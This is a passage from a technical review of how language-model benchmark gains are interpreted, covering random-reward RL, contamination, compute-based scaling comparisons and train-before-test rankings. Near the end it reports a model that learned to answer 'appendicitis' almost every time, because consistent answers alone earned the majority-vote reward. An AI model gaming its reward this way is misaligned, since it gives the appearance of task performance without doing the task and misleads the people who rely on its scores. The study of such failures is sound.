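With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Yue and colleagues allowed hundreds of attempts, so this is weak evidence of a new ability. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Random rewards had raised the same model's score on MATH-500, so Wu and colleagues conclude that memorized questions caused that rise. But the two tests differ in more than contamination. Long decimal calculations look nothing like competition problems, and the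 model may have fewer useful habits there for random rewards to strengthen.

### Random rewards that raise scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an unexpected gain on MATH-500. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the rule for giving rewards.

| Reward goes to | Gain on MATH-500, from 49.4 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
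| Known wrong answers that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Half of all attempts, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* points out that only the random reward does not depend on what the model writes, which makes it the purest control. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. OLMo improved substantially only when the rewards were correct.

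The starting score of 49.4 is close to the 50.6 that Wu and colleagues measured with the chat template. The next table compares the experiment's final scores, 70.8 with random rewards and 78.5 with correct ones, to the fairer baselines.

| Baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 49.4, as Shao and colleagues measured it | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| 64.3, in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues | 6.5 | 14.2 |
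| 72.2, question alone, by Wu and colleagues | −1.4 | 6.3 |

These recalculated gains are approximate, since the trained models might also score higher with a different prompt. But they suggest that random rewards mostly helped the model handle the prompt, and that correct rewards produced some further improvement. The results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, are consistent with this. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the others changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

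### Three explanations for the gains

A better prompt explains why the model had room to improve, but not how training on random rewards improved it. When rewards are random, GRPO still gives some attempts a positive advantage and others a negative one. Right and wrong answers are equally likely to benefit, so the effects should cancel out on average.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. The algorithm divides a token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once this ratio passes a limit, typically 1.2, a positive advantage can no longer raise it, but a negative one can still lower it. Below 0.8, the opposite applies. A token that began at a probability of 0.5 therefore gets pushed back whenever it leaves the range from 0.4 to 0.6. For a token that began at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which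 no probability can reach, so nothing pushes it back down. Its probability tends to rise over many updates, which would explain how random rewards strengthen the model's strongest habits.

One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code to reason through a problem, without running it. The model did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Before training, its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. If those rates had stayed the same, using code for every answer would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, so the habit can explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Llama gained from such rewards on two logic-puzzle tasks although it almost never wrote code, which is a further reason to doubt that code is the general explanation.

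Shao and colleagues discussed clipping in the original June 2025 version of their study but left the exact mechanism open. They made clipping their main explanation in a February 2026 revision. By then, Chen, Li and colleagues had published evidence against it in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025). They reported that clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens in this kind of training. When they repeated the random-reward training without clipping, the model often still improved, and with clipping it sometimes got worse.

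Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary updates are at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because the ordinary updates cancel out on average, and a small but consistent correction could still add up.

**Contamination.** The partial-prompt results suggest that random training could simply help the model recall answers it has seen. Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, January 2026) looked for signs of this inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B as it trained with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, the model became more confident of the correct answers but worse at predicting the full text, including the question. Llama and OLMo got worse at predicting both.

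The researchers also copied internal signals from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, to see where the correct answers reappeared. Layers 18 to 20 appeared to trigger the recall. Adjusting certain neurons in those layers could raise or lower the score on contaminated benchmarks.

Yan and colleagues used a weak test to choose their examples. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but any question the model had learned to solve would also meet that definition. On LiveMathBench, which had not leaked, accuracy rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that the model had learned to present its answers better, so they do not attribute every gain to memory.

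**Strength of the base model.** Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less harm to a model that already gets most answers right. If n of the G attempts in a group are correct, the credit that the correct attempts lose to random rewards averages

n(G − n) / G

With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are correct, so strong models get no advantage from the formula alone. Chen and colleagues add that a strong model's losses come more from failing to reward right answers than from rewarding wrong ones. Even so, the average loss equals all the credit that accurate rewards would have given. The argument therefore explains why strong models lose less and train more steadily, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

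In their experiments, a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 65.6 to 76.6 on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random-reward training, before the run without clipping became unstable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model that may also be contaminated, did not show similar gains. On harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving, while the larger QwQ-32B still gained.

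The Llama result does not rule out contamination, since Chen and colleagues report signs of it on MATH-500 in both the base model and its teacher. The Llama model's starting score is also suspiciously low. A distilled Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 84.9 in the retest, which allowed answers four times as long. The Llama model may have gained partly by learning to finish within the length limit.

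In *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), Gupta and Joshi review this dispute and consider it unresolved because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Nobody has compared the three explanations in a single experiment on uncontaminated questions, with the best available prompt for each base model. Researchers largely agree that a gain on an old benchmark is poor evidence that the reward taught the model anything. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a random-reward run as a control in studies of reinforcement learning. Most such studies need one, since Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

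Evidence from the models' internals also suggests that ordinary training with correct rewards can leave much of the base model's processing unchanged. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves results by changing which outputs a model tends to produce, without changing its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

### Random rewards as a probe of the base model

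In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use random-reward training as a measuring tool. Two base models with the same score may differ in how much they can gain from training. For example, two versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training both scored 3.5% on newly generated arithmetic word problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

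They call this potential reachability, defined as the highest average performance that a model can reach with a given training budget and a given set of permitted methods. Their probe measures the part that a model can reach without being told which answers are right:

Δ = (average accuracy after random-reward training) − (accuracy before)

The rewards are independent of the answers, so they carry no information about correctness, and any improvement must come from the model and the prompts. The researchers use correct answers only to test the model afterwards, and they average the results over repeated runs. The probe gives a minimum for what the base model can do, because another permitted method might bring out more.

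Mao and colleagues first tested whether models responded differently to training only because of the quality of their own answers, as the explanation based on model strength implies. They took one version of OLMo-2-7B from the end of its main pre-training and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each version generated a set of answers, and the researchers trained both versions on each set with identical random rewards. They ran each combination of model and answer set 16 times.

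| Source of the answers | Model trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | Before mid-training | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Before mid-training | During mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| During mid-training | Before mid-training | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| During mid-training | During mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more on average from both sets of answers. The answers and rewards were the same for both models, so the difference must come from the models themselves. The run that rose to 80.0 gained 66.5 points, almost all of the 72 points gained across the 16 runs, so the other 15 gained an average of about 0.4 points. The last row is better evidence than that rise, because its average gain stays near 12 points even without its best run.

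In another experiment, the team replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. In its best run, a version of OLMo-2-7B rose from 20.5% to 68.5% without training on any real questions. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction therefore seems to have brought out a way of answering that the model already had, and random rewards sometimes made it more consistent.

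The effect of training with rewards also changed as pre-training progressed. After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards improved OLMo-2-7B by more than half a point on average. At the end of main pre-training, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards only 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs reached 59% or more.

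The problems were newly generated, so leaked questions cannot fully explain these gains. Practice on similar questions might explain them, since OLMo-2's mid-training mixture includes data aimed at particular tasks. This would also fit with random rewards failing on Wu and colleagues' decimal calculations, which are a less familiar kind of problem.

A large gain from random rewards is good evidence that the base model already had most of what the task requires. A developer who then gets a similar gain from correct rewards has little reason to claim that the rewards taught the model to reason. The gain from random rewards does not show what kind of ability the training brought out, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned a more reliable way to produce answers.

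A small gain from random rewards reveals much less about the base model. At the end of main pre-training, OLMo-2-7B scored only 2.5% and barely responded to random rewards, yet correct rewards greatly raised its accuracy. The probe is also unstable. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points in only three. Results also depend on the task, so the probe can't rank base models in general. These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

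### Why outsiders often cannot run these tests

All of these methods need the weights of the base model, or at least unrestricted access to it, because the tester has to give it raw text, sample it many times to measure pass@k, or train it. Many developers, including those of the leading closed models, do not release their base models, so outsiders must rely on whatever baselines the developers publish.

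Testing the post-trained model is a poor substitute for testing the base model, because post-training can hide most signs of a benchmark leak. Wu and colleagues also tried partial-prompt completion on Qwen3, a later family from the same developer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the 14-billion-parameter base model completed 43.6% of them exactly, but the post-trained version completed only 7.4%.

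## Whether a score fits the model's pre-training compute

Outsiders who can't get a base model's weights can still check whether its score is plausible for its pre-training compute. They can plot the scores of many models against pre-training compute and fit a curve. A model far above the curve has done better than others trained with the same compute. Its developers may have found better data, prepared it for the test or trained it on a stronger model's output, but the plot alone doesn't show which. The most informative studies therefore add a second step, such as training every model for the test in the same way and plotting the scores again.

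### Fifty-six models before and after the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this for 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They included only models with a known number of training tokens, so that they could estimate compute with the usual formula. They then fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

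A is the model's accuracy and C is its pre-training compute. The constant r is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and about zero on GSM8K. Scores stay at that level until log C reaches c_e, then rise at a rate of α. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one (it is not the number of parameters here), so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. The last term, ε, is noise.

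Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores on a four-option test start to rise from the chance level of 25 at 10²² operations and gain 15 points with each tenfold increase. An older model trained with 10²⁴ operations should score 25 + 30 = 55. If θ is 7 points, a newer model with the same compute should score 62.

The team chose November 2023 because developers began to report practices around then that amount to training on the test task. The makers of StableLM 2, for example, rewrote some pre-training data to look more like question answering, and the Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their data mixtures by testing candidates on benchmarks. Moving the date two months earlier or later did not change the conclusion.

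At equal compute, the newer models scored 7.3 points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models for three passes on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Even the larger set came to only 600 million tokens over three passes, or 0.2% of the tokens used to pre-train the Pythia models, the oldest large group in the study. After fine-tuning, the newer and older models differed by about half a point on both tests. The older models had improved far more, some of them from chance level to well above it.

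The result is more precise for MMLU than for GSM8K. A separate regression estimated how much of the newer models' lead came from anything other than practice. For GSM8K the estimate was zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a real lead of up to about 6 points is still possible. For MMLU the same calculation gives an upper limit of less than 2 points.

### Checks on the result

The fine-tuning settings might have suited the older models better. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each newer model and kept the older models' settings unchanged. The MMLU difference moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones.

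They also recreated the lead deliberately. They took models from before November 2023, fine-tuned one copy of each on the practice data and compared it with the untouched copy. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When they fine-tuned both groups further on practice data, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each test. A classifier given only a model's compute and GSM8K score could tell newer models from older ones 74% of the time, but from fine-tuned older ones only 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

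In another check, the team rewrote ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) in the style of MMLU, with the answer options listed and labelled. Both are usually "cloze" tests, in which the prompt doesn't list the options and the tester checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation.

| Benchmark | Difference, cloze format | Difference, multiple choice | Difference, multiple choice after the same practice |
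|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions were the same in both formats, so memorization is unlikely to explain a lead that appears in only one of them. When the team made the opposite change and ran MMLU as a cloze test, the newer models' lead fell to 0.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

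The adjustment also changed how model families compared. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at every level of compute, and Pythia models of all sizes scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve. Pythia's training data contains little that resembles the tests, while Qwen 1.5's includes instruction data, so their original scores mostly reflected this difference. The adjustment moved the 56 models by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one of them by 16.

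The team measured progress as the area between the line of best scores at each level of compute before November 2023 and the line of best scores overall. The adjustment shrank this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Some of the remaining progress is useful in practice. Llama 3 8B matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train, but it has a ninth of the parameters and so is much cheaper to run.

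### Sudden jumps in ability

On some benchmarks, models score at chance over a wide range of scales and then improve quickly past a threshold, a pattern researchers call emergence. If that threshold depends on how much a model was trained on similar tasks, a score at chance is poor evidence that the base model is weak.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the threshold in the older models as they fine-tuned them. On MMLU, it fell from 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B, to 5.6 × 10²⁰, about the scale of Pythia 410M, after 64,000 fine-tuning examples. Scores also followed compute more closely after fine-tuning, with a straight line on the logarithm of compute explaining 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. The jump on MMLU remained when the team replaced all-or-nothing scoring, which some researchers say causes emergence, with a measure that gives credit for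 the probability assigned to the right answer.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) independently found the same shift in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, and measured scale by pre-training loss instead of compute. More fine-tuning data moved the threshold further towards weaker models, regularly enough to be useful for forecasting. Using only models trained with about a quarter of the compute, they could predict where untuned models would begin to improve on MMLU and GSM8K. On two other tests, they needed models trained with about half.

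They do not know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may speed up a change that more pre-training would have caused anyway, or bring out an ability the model already had. The second and third views of post-training disagree on this same question, and the position of the threshold doesn't settle it.

### Harder tests and newer models

The most recent models in the 56-model study date from June 2024, and none was trained to reason at length. The study's conclusion was also weaker when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same fine-tuned models on five harder tests from a later leaderboard.

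| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions, ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest MATH problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The newer models' leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 stayed statistically significant after practice. The researchers suggest that the practice data did not suit these tests, since it mostly contained four-option questions with little mathematical notation. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to a statistically insignificant 1.6, which supports their explanation for that test. For MATH Level 5, it is just as possible that the newer models were really better at hard mathematics.

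The method gave similar results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. Practice cut the newer models' lead from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K. The next section covers a later study in which Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt applied the same preparation to 61 models and many more benchmarks.

Reasoning models are simpler to compare, because models built on the same base have the same pre-training compute. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several models fine-tuned from it. When tested directly, the fine-tuned models led by an average of 27 points. After reinforcement learning meant to make all the models equally familiar with the task, the lead almost disappeared, though DeepSeek's distilled model kept its advantage.

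Recent work on compute uses far more models and looks at the best scores instead of the average. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and March 2026, most of them post-trained. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given compute fail to exceed:

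q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here z is log₁₀ C, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so the curve starts at y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L. The parameters a and β set where and how steeply it rises. The fit uses the 98th percentile because the best score at each level of compute depends on how many models people trained, and may come from a model whose training data included the test.

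The curve was fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, new models kept scoring above it. Unmodified base models also scored close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5. A post-trained model's MMLU-Pro score is therefore better evidence of its pre-training than its MATH Level 5 score is.

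The contrast is large for small models. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% in the earliest period to 94% in the most recent on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. However, a model with few parameters can still be trained with a lot of compute. Training a model of this size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, more than Llama 2 70B used. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues plotted the newest models against compute, the mathematics boundary had risen mainly at high compute, with little sign of improvement among models trained with less.

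One outlier in the study shows how a curve can flag a suspicious model. Qingy2024/Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of a one-billion-parameter base, scores 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next best models built on the same base reach 36% and 8%. Several developers usually reproduce a training method that works broadly, so an isolated high score suggests overfitting or leaked questions. The study did not investigate the cause, but the name "Benchmaxx" suggests the model may have been tuned to maximize benchmark scores.

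### What else can put a model above the curve

The comparison needs the number of parameters and training tokens, but many developers publish neither, and a guess that is too low can make a model look better than its compute explains. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate that ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 0.79. On that estimate, an outsider who guesses a third of the true compute would expect 50% from a model that should score 59%, and the 9-point difference would come entirely from the wrong guess. The comparison also leaves out the compute spent on post-training, which can be large for a reasoning model.

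Better pre-training data also lifts a model above the curve, and that lead is real. OpenLLaMA's second version differs from its first only in its training data, but it began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss on ordinary web text, that is, earlier in training. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned only the smallest models of each version and correctly predicted which version would improve earlier. The second version's advantage therefore also appeared when both had the same fine-tuning, as expected if its data was better.

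Some developers fall in between, choosing ordinary pre-training text because it resembles the benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested how much this helps. Using only the benchmarks' training sets, the researchers compared each example with 10 million web documents and scored each document by its highest rank for any example. They then trained a small classifier to predict these scores for the rest of the web data and kept the top 10% of the text. Even the best matches were only moderately similar to benchmark questions, so a search for leaked or imitated questions would not flag them.

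In a study of over 500 models trained with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations, some models were trained on data selected to match ten standard benchmarks. To reach the same average score on those benchmarks, models trained on data from DCLM-Baseline, a strong general filter, needed about 2.1 times as much compute, and models trained on unfiltered data needed 4.7 times as much. On a plot of score against compute, the models trained on benchmark-matched data would look remarkably efficient.

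Much of that efficiency did not carry over to other tests, as larger models with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens showed.

| Method of choosing the data | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Match the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Match the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The data matched to the ten benchmarks produced the best model on those ten and the worst of the three on the other 39. Matching a wider range of tests worked better, since data chosen for the 39 benchmarks did as well as the general filter on the ten it had not targeted, and slightly better when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different collection of web text. DCLM-Baseline's developers also chose it by testing candidates on benchmarks, so it is not a neutral standard, and the usual way of identifying "high quality" data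 already involves some preparation for the test.

Distillation causes a different problem, because the formula counts the student's compute but not the compute used to train the teacher and generate the examples. Microsoft's Phi models, trained partly on synthetic text, sit well above the curve for other families. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto think this uncounted compute is the likely reason (*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, 2024). Snell and colleagues also warn that their relation between loss and ability may not hold for distilled models.

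The same ambiguity affects an analysis by Mertens and colleagues of MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression resembles the one for the 56 models, but has a separate term for each major developer. They express each unexplained lead as the factor by which a developer would have to multiply compute to get the same gain. Relative to small developers, the factor is 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for release date. Based on the slope of their regression, that is about the difference between scoring 30% and 60% with the same compute. On MATH Level 5, models at the 90th percentile are 186 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

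They call the developers' part of this "secret sauce" and list fine-tuning strategies, better data, teacher models and engineering skill among its possible sources. They did not give the models equal practice before comparing them, so part of the developers' effect may come from preparation for the test. The larger spread in mathematics is consistent with that, and they suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. Among the highest-scoring models, compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance, so these explanations can account for less of it. They found only weak evidence that developers who focus on smaller models are more efficient, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

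### Inferring ability from many scores

When compute is unknown, the other benchmarks a model has taken can serve as the yardstick. Ruan and colleagues call this approach observational scaling laws. They assume that a few underlying abilities determine a model's scores on all benchmarks, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. In simplified notation:

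B_i ≈ w_i · S

S ≈ u × log C + v

S is a short list of numbers describing the model's abilities. B_i is the model's score on benchmark i, and w_i gives the weight of each ability in that benchmark. The values of u and v differ between model families. The predicted score on a new task is a weighted sum of the abilities, passed through an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 100%.

They estimated the abilities from the scores of 77 base models in 21 families, using principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of variables that account for most of the variation. Three components explained about 97% of it. The first, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80%. The second mainly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

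The researchers can then convert a model's abilities into the compute that a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match them. If a model trained with 10²³ operations matches a Llama 2 model trained with 10²⁴, its developers got ten times as much from their compute as Meta did. The possible explanations are the same as for any other model above the curve. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly points out that earlier benchmark scaling laws lost accuracy because they ignored systematic differences between families.

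A more specific warning sign is a model that scores much higher on one benchmark than its other scores predict. Ruan and colleagues used a similar procedure for forecasting, not for detecting test preparation. They predicted GSM8K scores from abilities estimated on other benchmarks. A model that scores well above its GSM8K prediction may have been trained for that test or on its questions, or its developers may have specialized it in mathematics. The method assumes no contamination, and it misses preparation that covers many benchmarks, because that raises the estimated abilities too and keeps the scores consistent with one another.

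Zhang, Jin and colleagues used a version of this idea to look for inflated scores on AIME 2025. They predicted each model's AIME score from its MATH-500 score:

logit(AIME 2025) = a + b × logit(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released after 6 February 2025, otherwise 0)

The logit turns a percentage into log-odds. Only models released after the exam could have trained on its questions, so leaks should make γ positive. Among 90 models with comparable MATH-500 scores, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The researchers found no clear sign of inflation but could not rule out a modest amount. The test can also detect only preparation that helps more on AIME 2025 than on MATH-500. General practice in competition mathematics would raise both scores and could leave γ near zero.

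## Whether a lead survives when every model gets the same preparation

Testers can also reduce differences in preparation by giving every model the same benchmark-specific training before the test. The 56-model study used this method to explain why newer models outscored older ones with the same compute. Later studies use it to rank models in general, including reasoning models built on the same base. If a lead disappears after this training, it probably came from preparation that the other models could get with little training. If the lead survives, the leader may have a better base, or its earlier training may be hard to replace with a small amount of new training.

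### How train-before-test works

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call the procedure train-before-test and apply it in five steps:

1. Choose a benchmark that comes with at least 1,000 training questions, and set some of them aside as a validation set.
2. Fine-tune every model on the same training questions for five passes, once at each of three learning rates.
3. For each model, keep the version that does best on the validation set.
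4. Give that version the test questions, without solved examples.
5. Rank the models, repeat the process with other benchmarks and compare the rankings.

The team chose each model's learning rate using the validation set, so test scores didn't influence the choice. For instruction-tuned models, they also tried training with and without the chat template and kept the better version. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a light form of training that is less likely to teach a model an entirely new skill but may leave some models underprepared.

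The study covers 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks. That makes 1,464 fine-tuned models, chosen from at least three times as many training runs.

To compare two rankings, the team used Kendall's τ, which looks at every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, unrelated rankings about 0, and reversed rankings −1. Sixty-one models form 1,830 pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.52 means two benchmarks order 76% of those pairs the same way.

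### Sixty-one models on 24 benchmarks

When Zhang and colleagues tested the models directly, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52. After train-before-test it was 0.76, so the share of model pairs on which two benchmarks disagreed fell from 24% to 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The table shows how well some of the benchmarks agreed with the other 23.

| Benchmark | Direct evaluation | Direct evaluation with five solved examples | After the same training |
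|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (short factual questions) | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 24 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Without any training, five solved examples in the prompt produced over a third of the average improvement. Some of the original disagreement therefore arose because models had not been shown what kind of answer the test required.

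The team also applied principal component analysis to the scores. The first component, which acts as a single overall measure of ability, explained 70% of the variation under direct evaluation and 86% after equal training. This measure rose with pre-training compute. If the benchmarks measured several independent strengths, those strengths should have remained visible after training for each test. Much of the apparent specialization therefore seems to have come from uneven practice.

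These results are less informative about reasoning benchmarks. On 22 of the 24 tests, the model only assigns probabilities to given answers, and GSM8K is the only test that requires it to write out a solution to a mathematics problem. The team also dropped five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models did not improve on them with training. Agreement would probably be lower if they were included.

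### Models of the same size

The agreement between rankings comes largely from differences in scale. Among the models with published token counts, the largest pre-training compute is nearly 6,000 times the smallest, so almost any sensible test should rank many pairs in the same order. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the agreement within groups of similarly sized models.

| Parameters (billions) | τ, direct evaluation | τ, after the same training |
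|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Equal training made the benchmark rankings more consistent in every group, but a τ of 0.28 means that two benchmarks still rank 36% of model pairs in opposite orders, compared with about 50% for unrelated rankings. τ rose only from 0.25 to 0.30 for the Yi models, which all had similar amounts of pre-training compute, but from 0.25 to 0.88 for the Pythia models, which all trained on 300 billion tokens and differ mainly in size.

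Train-before-test can therefore show that a small, well-prepared model has a weaker base than a much larger one. It is less reliable for deciding which of two 7-billion-parameter models has the better base, and people often want to know this when they suspect that one developer has prepared its model more heavily. A tester comparing two such models should use several benchmarks and expect some to disagree.

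### Why perplexity before training matters

The same fine-tuning recipe could produce consistent rankings simply because some models respond better to LoRA, which would raise their scores on every benchmark. To check this, before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, arXiv abstracts and Stack Exchange questions from 2025. All the models came out before 2025, so they could not have trained on these texts.

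Base models' perplexity rankings agreed closely with their rankings after fine-tuning (average τ = 0.78). Perplexity was measured before fine-tuning, so it cannot reflect how well a model responds to fine-tuning, and the agreement must largely reflect something the models already had. Practice on exam questions should also do little to improve a model's predictions of new Wikipedia articles. A base model that scores higher than other models on a benchmark but predicts new text less well is therefore a good candidate for further testing.

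The check works much less well on models that have already been post-trained. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was 0.51, because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while worsening predictions of ordinary text. An outsider who has only the post-trained weights therefore loses most of the check's benefit.

It also depends on differences in scale. Among the same-sized variants that Zeng and colleagues compared, the model with lower perplexity was usually the worse one after fine-tuning. The variants' accuracy at answering questions from supplied documents, given five solved examples, predicted the better fine-tuned model in 70 to 77% of pairs. A classifier that combined five such measures did little better, at about 75%. When two models are closely matched, a tester still has to train them to find out which is better.

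### When a benchmark has no training set

Many reasoning benchmarks, including AIME, have no official training questions, so a tester has to choose data from elsewhere. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets. Its MATH-500 score varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset, which is more than many of the leads a tester might want to check. A dataset that suits one model also may not suit another.

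Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. In the first stage, the model practises that question with GRPO for 100 rounds, making 32 attempts each time. This teaches it the form of the task. In the second stage, it practises the test questions themselves without the answer key. It makes 32 attempts at a question, and training treats the most common answer as correct:

r = 1 if an attempt gives the most common of the 32 answers, and 0 otherwise

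Finally, the model takes the test. When Wang and Heckel used a different question in the first stage, the MATH-500 score changed by less than 1 point. That comparison makes the method look a little better than it is, because they varied only one example here but the whole data source in the fine-tuning test. The method also made model rankings more consistent across tests. The correlation between model scores on GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

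The first stage can be essential. On a clinical benchmark with four possible diagnoses, Qwen2.5-1.5B skipped it and trained directly on majority voting. It learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because giving consistent answers was enough to earn the reward. With one labelled case for each diagnosis, MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%. Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, although its first score was worse than guessing and gave little sign that it knew anything useful about the cases.

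### Qwen2.5-Math and its descendants

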